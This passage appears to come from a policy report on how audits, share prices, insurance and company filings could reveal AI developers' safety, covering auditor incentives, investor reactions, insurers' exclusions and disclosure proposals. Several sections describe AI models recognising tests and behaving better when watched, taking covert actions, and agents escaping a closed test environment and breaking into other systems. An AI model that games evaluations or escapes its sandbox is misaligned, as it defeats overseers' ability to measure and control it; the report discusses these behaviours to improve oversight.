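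The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a randomised trial of an alternative.

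The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

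Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Many auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their characters. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the worst ones cut their emissions.

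Because the four changes were made together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Refusing a fee does not by itself make an AI evaluator independent, because developers still choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR has acknowledged that this concern influenced some of its editorial decisions at OpenAI. Reuters reported in October that both developers had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Random assignment would address this dependence on developers better, but it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors and somebody other than the developer to run it.

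Repeat measurement is easier to copy. A second evaluator could re-examine a random tenth of the transcripts that the first had cleared and publish how often the two disagreed. This works for records and test results, which resemble smokestack readings, but much less well for a judgement that risk is low. Gujarat's plants also faced a legal limit, so a false reading was clearly false, whereas AI developers mostly write their own thresholds.

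Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be paid by someone other than the audited company, and require this at their third level. They also note that auditors in other fields are commonly expected to earn no more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. That limit is hard to meet in such a small industry. An audit firm that served all nine developers in the AI Safety Index for equal fees would earn 11% of its fees from each, and a firm that served only three would earn a third from each.

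### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a thousand transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. Newer models are much more capable, so there is little reason to think they are worse at this.

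Models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule to reach a goal. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and when the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions when aware of a test and more when unaware. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

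If a model can recognise tests, an otherwise sound calculation can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. It will then misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. An examiner who runs 500 tests has a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.999^500). If she sees none, she would use the rule of three to report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.6%, when the rate in real tasks is 1%. With more tests, she would become more certain of an estimate near 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate.

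Examiners have several ways to partly address the problem of models detecting tests. They can read a model's reasoning for signs that it has detected a possible test, which is one use of the raw reasoning that Transluce will see at OpenAI. A model may detect a possible test without writing that down, though. Examiners with access to a model's internal workings can also try to suppress its internal representation of being tested, then repeat the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Ordinary outside testers can't use this method because they can only send the model questions.

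Examiners can also check how a developer's agents behave in real work by searching transcripts of their everyday tasks, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's test-detecting software in a similar way, by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. The drawback is that examiners find misbehaviour only after it has happened.

For an insurer, the most dependable approach may be to test the safeguards instead of the model. Whether a test environment has a working internet connection doesn't depend on what the model inside it believes. An examiner can also try to get out of the environment herself and see whether an alarm goes off.

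### Findings that go out of date

On 5 November, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. By then Anthropic had newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. A finding about an AI model can become irrelevant as soon as the developer replaces the model, whereas a company's profits last year are some guide to its profits this year.

Smaller changes can undermine an audit's finding too. Without changing the model, a developer may give it a new tool, loosen a filter, or change the instructions it receives with every request. Suppose a developer makes one such change a week, and each has a 2% chance of making the finding false. The finding then has a 59% chance of still being true after six months (0.98^26) and a 35% chance after a year. If audits were annual, as is normal in accounting, each finding would probably be false by the time of the next audit.

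Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review what changes slowly, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would each trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour and settings. Auditors at the second level would also check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

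Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the ways people can access the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had looked again. Under a similar rule in aviation, an organisation that no longer meets its requirements has to seek an amendment to its approval.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. Accountants have rough financial thresholds for this, but no one has agreed how much more capable a model must become before an auditor should start again. If the threshold is too low, weekly updates will keep every certificate under review, and readers will learn to ignore the warnings. If the developer sets the threshold, a careless company can call every change minor. A simple safeguard would be to have certificates expire after a fixed period, say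 three months, even if the developer reports no changes.

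## What share prices and insurance terms show

Investors and insurers lose money if they wrongly trust a developer, while an auditor may lose some reputation, so share prices and insurance terms might reflect a more careful judgement of a developer's safety than a grade or certificate does. Extracting that judgement from a share price takes some work, because prices move every day for reasons unrelated to safety.

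### How an event study works

To find out how investors reacted to a piece of news, researchers use an *event study*. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, calculate the return it should have had on the day of the news, and subtract that from the actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. Researchers usually estimate both from 100 days or more of ordinary trading before the event. They then add up the abnormal returns over a few days, because news can leak early or take time to affect prices. *Stock price reaction to power outages following extreme weather events* (2022), for example, covers the period from two days before a Texas power cut to two days after it. The estimated fall in the affected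 companies' shares was similar under four different formulas for the expected return.

Competitors make the calculation harder. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives an example in which bad news about the chipmaker Intel leads investors to buy shares in its rival AMD. An industry index that includes AMD then rises, and a researcher who subtracts the index's change from Intel's will exaggerate Intel's loss. A comparison could also understate a loss. If one AI developer's agents break into a bank and investors expect new laws for the whole industry, every developer's shares may fall, and comparing that company with the others would hide most of its loss.

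### What incidents cost shareholders

There is little research on AI incidents at listed companies. Across 120 AI service failures, share prices fell on average, and they fell further at small companies and in more recent years. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21.04% at five American financial companies. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, a single collapse could produce the larger figure. If one share fell by 90% and the other four by 4% each, the average loss would be about 21%.

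Researchers have studied data breaches for much longer and mostly find small losses. In 2004, Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan reported that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. In 2021, Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found a loss of about 1% when attackers took customers' financial information, and no clear loss when they didn't. Investors therefore seem to care about what a breach will cost the company rather than the breach itself.

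Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) collected incidents from newswire headlines between 2012 and 2022 and found losses about as large as those in earlier studies. Standard calculations for that decade give a median loss of $123 million per incident at companies listed in the United States. These estimates may be overstated, because the average effect was no longer statistically significant after researchers corrected for biases in the method. Such biases can arise because shares become more volatile around an incident, so a large fall is more likely to be due to chance than it looks.

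Headlines are also a skewed sample, since journalists prefer to cover serious breaches. In *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, Ostertág and Stanek instead used the reports that American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and still found a measurable effect. But companies only have to report incidents they consider material, so minor breaches are missing from this sample too.

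Investors react to news about what AI can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that usually move with the AI sector to shares that don't. The first group did better, especially around major model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There is no comparable study of safety news from the same companies.

The break-ins of summer 2026 would have been an obvious test, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time. The shares of a company that owns part of OpenAI are a poor substitute. If the stake makes up 7% of that company's value, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value lowers the company's value by only 0.7%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's listing after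 the Hugging Face attack, probably until 2027. If the attack caused the delay, the delay may have cost OpenAI's shareholders more than any other consequence of the attack, but no share price reflected that cost.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. The Tech Portal puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale to six technology companies. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares dropped as low as $73.85 on 25 November, then reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, a rise of 65%.

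During this rise, on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted the decision, so it was a better test of Anthropic's willingness to give something up for safety than the pauses that followed the summer's break-ins. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

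According to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026), the shares were up 10.5% around midday, when the Nasdaq Composite index was up 1.2%. Assuming no drift, the abnormal return was 9.3% if Anthropic's β was 1, and 8.1% if it was 2. The shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to estimate β properly, but the abnormal return was large on any plausible estimate. It is harder to work out what caused it, and so whether it shows that investors reward caution.

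Several other things could explain the rise in Anthropic's shares. The German investor page *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists speculation about strong November revenue, reports of a forthcoming announcement about encryption, and Anthropic's addition to the global MSCI indices at the close of trading. Funds that track those indices had to buy the shares regardless of the delay. Cybersecurity companies also rose sharply, with Cloudflare up 11.8% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). Anthropic's postponement of a model gave investors little reason to buy those companies, so other news was probably moving prices. Amodei had also called for a federal law to slow the most advanced developers, and shareholders may have liked the prospect of restrictions on Anthropic's rivals.

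The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Anthropic's market value increased by about $190 billion, to nearly $1.42 trillion. For safety to explain the whole increase, investors would have had to lower their estimated probability of a company-ending incident by about 15 percentage points in one day, and a six-week delay can't plausibly justify a change that large.

A few more weeks of trading won't do much to show whether investors value safety. Suppose Anthropic's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 6%, which is plausible for such a volatile new share. A single piece of safety news would have to move the price by about 12% to stand out from chance. If safety news moved the price by 2% on average, researchers would need about 71 announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At a market value of $1.5 trillion, a 2% move is worth $30 billion, so investors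 could be valuing safety very highly without anyone being able to tell.

The task should become easier once trading becomes less volatile. With a standard deviation of 2%, eight announcements would be enough. Researchers would still have to leave out days when something else was sure to move the price. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* mentions two such days: December 15, when holders of up to 303 million shares become free to sell, and December 18, when Anthropic may join the Nasdaq-100 index.

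### Analysts' valuations

Analysts publish their reasoning, so their work could show whether they place a value on safety even if the share price doesn't. Morningstar's *Anthropic IPO* values the shares at $92 and lists training in safety and alignment among the company's main lasting advantages over competitors, but it doesn't put a number on this advantage. Its pessimistic and optimistic values, $25 and $188, depend on how fast businesses adopt AI, whether models keep improving and how much computing capacity becomes available.

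Safety could support Anthropic's prices by reassuring customers. In Morningstar's *What the Anthropic IPO Means for Client Portfolios*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argues that cheaper models that anyone can download tend to lack the guardrails and safety record businesses want for high-stakes work. PitchBook (2026) also grades AI developers for quality, giving Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8, but safety isn't one of the five dimensions it names.

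Other analysts' price targets range from $100 to $155, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), and their arguments are mostly about revenue, profit margins and the cost of running the models. Analysts at the banks that handled the listing couldn't publish their views until mid-December.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, has come closest to putting a number on how regulation affects Anthropic's value. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* reports that he first valued the company at $1.475 trillion, assuming revenue of $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5% after "regulatory drag". On those assumptions, each percentage point of margin lost to regulation would reduce operating profit in 2036 by $10 billion. If tax takes a quarter of that profit and the rest stays level after 2036, losing the point would reduce the company's value today by about $30 billion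 at his 9.74% cost of capital. Damodaran later assumed more regulatory drag and higher computing costs, and Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* reports a revised valuation of about $1.35 trillion.

Regulatory drag is not the same as danger, though, since a careful developer might face just as much of it as a careless one under the same new laws. In Damodaran's worst case, the company fails because of low revenue, low margins and expensive computing, not because of an accident.

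An analyst could adjust a valuation for the risk of accidents. If Anthropic had a 1% chance each year of an incident that made its shares worthless, it would have about a 90% chance of reaching 2036 without one (0.99^10). If nearly all its value comes from profits after that date, the shares should be worth roughly 10% less, or about $140 billion on Damodaran's first estimate. An indicator that could distinguish a 1% yearly risk of ruin from a 2% risk would therefore matter a great deal to shareholders, even if ordinary break-ins hardly affect them.

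### What shareholders can do with what they learn

An investor who detected a problem at Anthropic could sell their shares but do little else. The seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that this power extends to shareholder proposals generally. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal for an outside safety review even if every other shareholder voted for it.

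The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, elects four of the seven directors. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), ordinary shareholders would need 85% of their votes to take those seats back, even after the founders' share has gone. The same article notes that lenders, who own no shares, can negotiate reporting duties and vetoes. A bank could therefore make a loan conditional on prompt notice of serious incidents, which the buyer of an ordinary share can't do.

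This arrangement could help or hurt safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic's warning that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. The founders could, for example, delay a profitable model even if impatient shareholders objected, but they could equally take more risk than shareholders want. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like one devoted to AI safety. Damodaran calls the voting structure a "value discounter" in NDTV's *Ahead Of IPO, Top Valuation Guru Says Anthropic's Share Voting Structure Would*, but that discount reflects shareholders' weak voting rights, not how dangerous the company's AI might be.

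Index funds have even less choice, because they must hold a company for as long as it stays in their index. If they are worried, they can only vote or talk to management. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta but casts about 61% of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals there failed in May 2026.

A shareholder proposal can win a low share of the total vote despite much wider support among shareholders who don't control the company. In 2024, about 17% of votes at Meta backed a proposal by the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on misinformation from generative AI. If Zuckerberg, who holds 61% of the votes, opposed it, at least two-fifths of the other votes were in favour. A similar proposal won about 18% at Alphabet, where the founders also hold a majority of the votes. At Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, Arjuna's proposal won about 21% in December 2023, and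 a proposal about where the company gets its AI training data won about 36% a year later. None of these proposals concerned catastrophic risks or break-ins by AI agents.

Shareholder proposals can still be a useful warning. Activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Investors who took the activists seriously would have been right about Meta, but activists at many companies have raised problems that never cost shareholders anything.

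Some large investors publish what they expect of companies without tying it to a price. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its views on responsible AI, asking boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, be open about it and manage the risks. The fund also publishes its votes five days before each meeting, so other shareholders can vote the same way. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting, introduced an AI policy for the 2025 season. It generally won't base a recommendation on how a board oversees AI unless a serious incident has occurred. If poor oversight has harmed shareholders, it may recommend voting against the responsible directors. Because that policy penalizes boards after a failure, it gives them little reason to disclose early signs of one.

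### Exclusions, questions and certificates

Insurers have a stronger reason than shareholders to estimate the risk in advance, because they have to set a price before they cover it, but many have preferred not to cover it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Berkley's exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

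We can't infer anything about an individual developer from a general exclusion, because it applies to careful and careless policyholders alike. Akerlof's argument would lead us to expect such an exclusion if insurers can't tell good risks from bad ones. Insurers may also adopt one because they fear that many claims will arrive at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that causes thousands of losses at once. Aon earns money by arranging cover for difficult risks, so it benefits when clients think those risks are large, but the arithmetic is sound, since ten thousand claims of $5 million would total $50 billion.

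Some insurers cover AI, usually for companies that use it rather than those that train the most capable models. Before offering cover, an underwriter typically asks what the system does, which decisions it can make without human approval, how the company tests it and what has already gone wrong. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies pay out if a system performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time in the insurer's tests falls to 85%. This cover is sensible because both sides can measure the error rate, but it is much less useful against an agent that breaks out of its test environment once in 47,000 runs.

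The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with certification to a standard called AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor checks the company's controls, and testers attack the AI agent to see whether they can make it misbehave, then repeat the technical tests at least every three months. Frequent tests are an advantage over an annual audit because agents change quickly.

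The start-up wrote the standard, promotes the certificate and sells insurance to companies that obtain it, so it gains if customers trust the certificate. It also has a reason to make the standard strict, because weak tests would leave it with more claims. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss it bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. There is no public comparison of claims from certified and uncertified agents. Without one, the certificate is evidence only that an agent passed certain tests, and a lower premium for certified agents would show only that an insurer considers them less risky.

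AI developers have found insurance hard to buy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to provide enough cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic isn't a neutral source on this, because disclosing a risk makes a company harder to sue over it later. But it had no obvious reason to look uninsurable to the investors it wanted to attract.

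### Confidential ratings of nuclear plants

Safety ratings can affect what American nuclear plants pay for insurance. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plants' operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other plants, to inspect each site and observe and interview workers. It then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, which considers them when setting premiums.

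INPO also presents the ratings at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company has to face the other chief executives. The embarrassment may matter more than the premium. The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon explosion recommended that the oil industry create a body similar to INPO.

American nuclear operators have a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. The law requires them to buy about $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together would cover around $16 billion. Nine AI developers would have to promise almost $1.8 billion each to create a fund of the same size. Some could easily afford this, and all of them would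 then want to know how the others test their models.

There is little evidence that INPO's ratings predict accidents, because outsiders can't see the ratings. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. But the government's regulator became stricter and operators gained experience over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut, in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records of governance can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. This finding is based on what they told the researchers, not on measured premiums.

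AI developers would find it harder to copy the inspections than to copy the fund. Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in different regions, so they lose little by letting staff from another company inspect their plants. OpenAI would be reluctant to let Anthropic's engineers study how it trains its models. A rating body for developers would probably need inspectors who don't work for a competitor, and few such people have the necessary skills.

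### What cyber insurers have learned

Cyber insurers have thousands of policyholders and frequent claims, so they can test their indicators against those claims. At first they did little of this testing. In 2019, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues published a study of policies and pricing documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. They found that many insurers had based prices mainly on a customer's revenue and industry, and that some had borrowed competitors' rates because they had no claims data of their own.

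Later evidence suggests that some security indicators do predict incidents. In 2015, Yang Liu and colleagues tried to predict breaches from 258 features that anybody can observe from outside an organisation, such as misconfigured servers and malicious traffic from its network. Their method flagged 90% of the organisations that later had a reported breach and 10% of those that didn't.

False alarms matter less to an insurer than to an investigator. If 2% of 10,000 customers suffer a breach each year, the method would flag 180 of the 200 victims along with 980 other customers, so about 84% of the alarms would be false. But flagged customers would have a 15.5% chance of a breach and the rest only 0.2%, so an insurer could charge the two groups very different premiums. If it has enough customers for these averages to hold, it doesn't need to know which ones will have a breach.

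Companies that sell cyber insurance report similar results. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' security questionnaires with their claims. Customers that had hardened their systems, such as by switching off unneeded features, were less than one-fifth as likely to have an incident. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helped only when companies applied it to all their sensitive data and remote access, so a simple yes-or-no question about it would mislead an insurer. Coalition, which sells both cyber insurance and security services, reported in 2024 that customers with a certain type of Cisco device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Both companies profit if customers buy more protection, and neither has published all the data behind its figures. Still, both could check their indicators against real claims, which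 no scorecard of AI developers can do.

Self-reported security is less reliable. In a 2021 research review, Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme noted studies in which organisations with more security measures also reported more incidents. Those organisations may have been larger and more attractive to attackers, or better at noticing attacks. AI developers' incident reports have the same weakness, and there are too few developers for an insurer to correct for it statistically.

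The most promising customers for an AI insurer to study are the thousands of businesses that use AI agents. The insurer could record which permissions each business gives its agents and whether a person approves risky actions, then compare these records with claims. Within a few years, this might produce indicators as good as those in cyber insurance. The insurer could use them to price cover for a shop's customer-service agent, but not to judge whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind is more likely to lose control of an unreleased model.

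### Losses above the policy limit

Even an insurer with perfect information about a developer would charge only for the losses it has to pay. Every policy has a limit, and the insurer's expected payout for the year is

expected payout = sum over possible incidents of (yearly chance × the smaller of the loss and the limit)

The table applies this to a policy with a limit of $1 billion. The figures are invented.

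| Incident | Yearly chance | Loss | Insurer pays | Expected loss per year | Expected payout per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | $200 million | $200 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 million |

The catastrophe accounts for ten-elevenths of the expected loss but only one-eleventh of the expected payout. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would prevent ten times as much expected harm as halving the chance of an ordinary incident, but it should lower the developer's premium by only about $500,000 instead of about $5 million. A developer that wanted cheaper insurance would therefore work on ordinary incidents first. And if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the premium wouldn't change. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company, whom neither the insurer nor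 the shareholders have to compensate in full.

Raising the limit would help, but insurers tend to stop covering the largest losses once they recognise them. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously disrupt a whole country, so a low premium on such a policy is not evidence that these attacks are unlikely.

Outsiders could learn more from how insurers divide large policies into layers. One insurer might cover the first $500 million of a loss and another the next $500 million. If the second insurer charges $10 million a year, it must think the chance of having to pay the full $500 million in a given year is less than 2%, or it would expect to lose money. If a developer published the price of each layer, outsiders could roughly estimate how likely insurers think losses of different sizes are. Losses above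 the highest layer on sale would have no price, and by Anthropic's own account these could include a catastrophic incident.

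## Company filings today and proposals for better disclosure

Anthropic's warning about insurance comes from its share prospectus. American law requires a company that lists its shares to describe what could harm the business, in a section called *risk factors*. After listing, it must file regular reports and announce some important events within days. Investors can often recover losses caused by a false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A prospectus is therefore harder to dismiss than a blog post, and a natural place to look for safety indicators.

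### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes its prospectus, on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which listed in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for them.

A long list of risk factors doesn't show that a developer is either dangerous or frank. Anthropic had more reason than most companies to protect itself with warnings, because the rule that protects established listed companies when their forecasts turn out wrong doesn't cover initial public offerings. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has tried to discourage padding by requiring a short summary when the risk factors section exceeds 15 pages, and Anthropic's section is six times that length.

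Much of the disclosure in company filings is boilerplate, standard wording that is equally true of careful and careless developers. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for its aim of benefiting humanity. Anthropic won't assure investors that it will achieve this purpose, or that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks will succeed. No developer could honestly promise either, so investors learn nothing specific about Anthropic from these disclaimers.

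The passages about past events are more useful. In the first of its 88 risk factors, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic states that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended or misaligned ways. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. The past tense matters legally because a federal appeals court, in cases against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, let shareholders sue over risk factors that presented a problem as a mere possibility when it had already occurred. The threat of such a lawsuit can push a company to admit an incident, although legal threats often discourage candour.

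The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. Investors could judge how much Anthropic gave up if they knew how long the delay lasted and what it cost.

Measured indicators are much scarcer. Reuters reported that a draft of the prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, and neither Mint nor CBS News mentions one in its account of the published filing. The closest is Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion it took in during the first nine months. Mint thinks the violators probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, so the figure combines commercial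 copying with potentially dangerous misuse, which an insurer would want separated. The percentage also depends on how well Anthropic catches violators.

A prospectus can be a poor guide to what a company will do. After reading Anthropic's prospectus closely, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that it would slow its development only if the whole industry did. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic postponed training its next model without waiting for its competitors. Its lawyers may have kept firmer promises out of the prospectus because breaking one there could lead to a lawsuit.

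Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit, and Delaware law requires such companies to report on that benefit at least every two years. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company's progress under five headings and includes comments from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic wrote the assessment itself, and progress under one heading, "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law", depends largely on other companies and governments. The foreword's figures, such as the more than 33,000 serious security flaws Claude helped find, measure the model's benefits, not how often it causes harm.

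### Mostly good news between annual reports

Listed companies announce important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Strauss and colleagues, working for the Social Science Research Council, collected 7,856 of these reports about AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, classified the tone of those with enough readable text, labelling 4,952 positive (about two-thirds), 1,367 negative (under a fifth) and 1,121 neutral.

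Most of the reports concerned business deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies presumably sign many more contracts than they have serious failures, so this alone doesn't show that they were hiding accidents. Measuring concealment would require an independent list of AI incidents at listed companies and a check of how many led to an 8-K.

The largest companies filed few of these reports. In almost three years, Amazon filed 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Google nine. An event that would be material to a small software company can be too small to matter to Amazon's shareholders. Companies also seemed unsure where to put AI news, and mostly reported AI's effects under an optional heading for miscellaneous events.

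Annual reports mention AI risk more often than they used to, but usually in general terms. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis by the software company Arize AI, which found that 56% of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk factor in their latest reports in 2024. SEC staff have repeatedly written to companies asking for more detail.

### An incident rule modelled on cybersecurity

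Strauss and colleagues want a new 8-K heading for AI incidents, similar to the one the SEC introduced for cybersecurity in 2023. A company would have to report an AI failure that meaningfully affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. For example, a bank would report that its model had mispriced loans, and a software company would report that it had suddenly lost access to an outside model its product relies on. Once a year, each company would also explain how it uses AI, who oversees it, how it tests and monitors its systems, and which suppliers it depends on. Standard machine-readable labels would make the answers easier to compare.

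This rule would miss much of what outsiders want to know about AI developers, because whether a company must report an incident depends on how much it affects the business. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a supposedly closed test in May, they did no meaningful damage to the company's business. OpenAI would therefore not have had to report the escape, although it was an early warning of the attack on Hugging Face. Even a successful break-in might harm a developer's business too little to require a report.

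A lawyer could still argue that such a break-in is material, because American courts weigh both the probability and the size of an uncertain event. Suppose the break-in made investors raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a ruinous accident from 1% to 1.5%. At a company worth $1.4 trillion, the expected yearly loss would rise by $7 billion. But nobody can prove that a particular break-in justifies that extra half a percentage point, and the company is the first to decide whether to file. A better rule for developers would name the event, such as any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, and require a report regardless of the event's cost.

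The proposal includes a list of internal warning signs, such as an unusual change in how often users get past a model's safeguards. These signs would prompt a company to consider filing but would not by themselves determine whether it files. The SEC could add models' escapes from test environments to the list, which would at least make them harder for managers to ignore.

Strauss and colleagues believe that the cybersecurity rule, backed by prosecutions, has made reports faster and easier to compare. The rule has also had problems. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies not to use the new heading for incidents they hadn't judged material, because investors might mistake a minor incident for a serious one. The four-day deadline starts only when a company decides that an incident is material, so a slow investigation postpones the report, even though the rule forbids unreasonable delay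 in making that decision.

Companies may also fear that a frank report will become evidence against them. Strauss and colleagues cite a count in which securities class actions over statements about AI rose from seven in 2023 to 14 in 2024. Aviation offers one way to encourage candour. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. AI developers could report near misses in this way and disclose break-ins publicly. The disadvantage is that investors would learn what goes wrong in the industry but not at which company.

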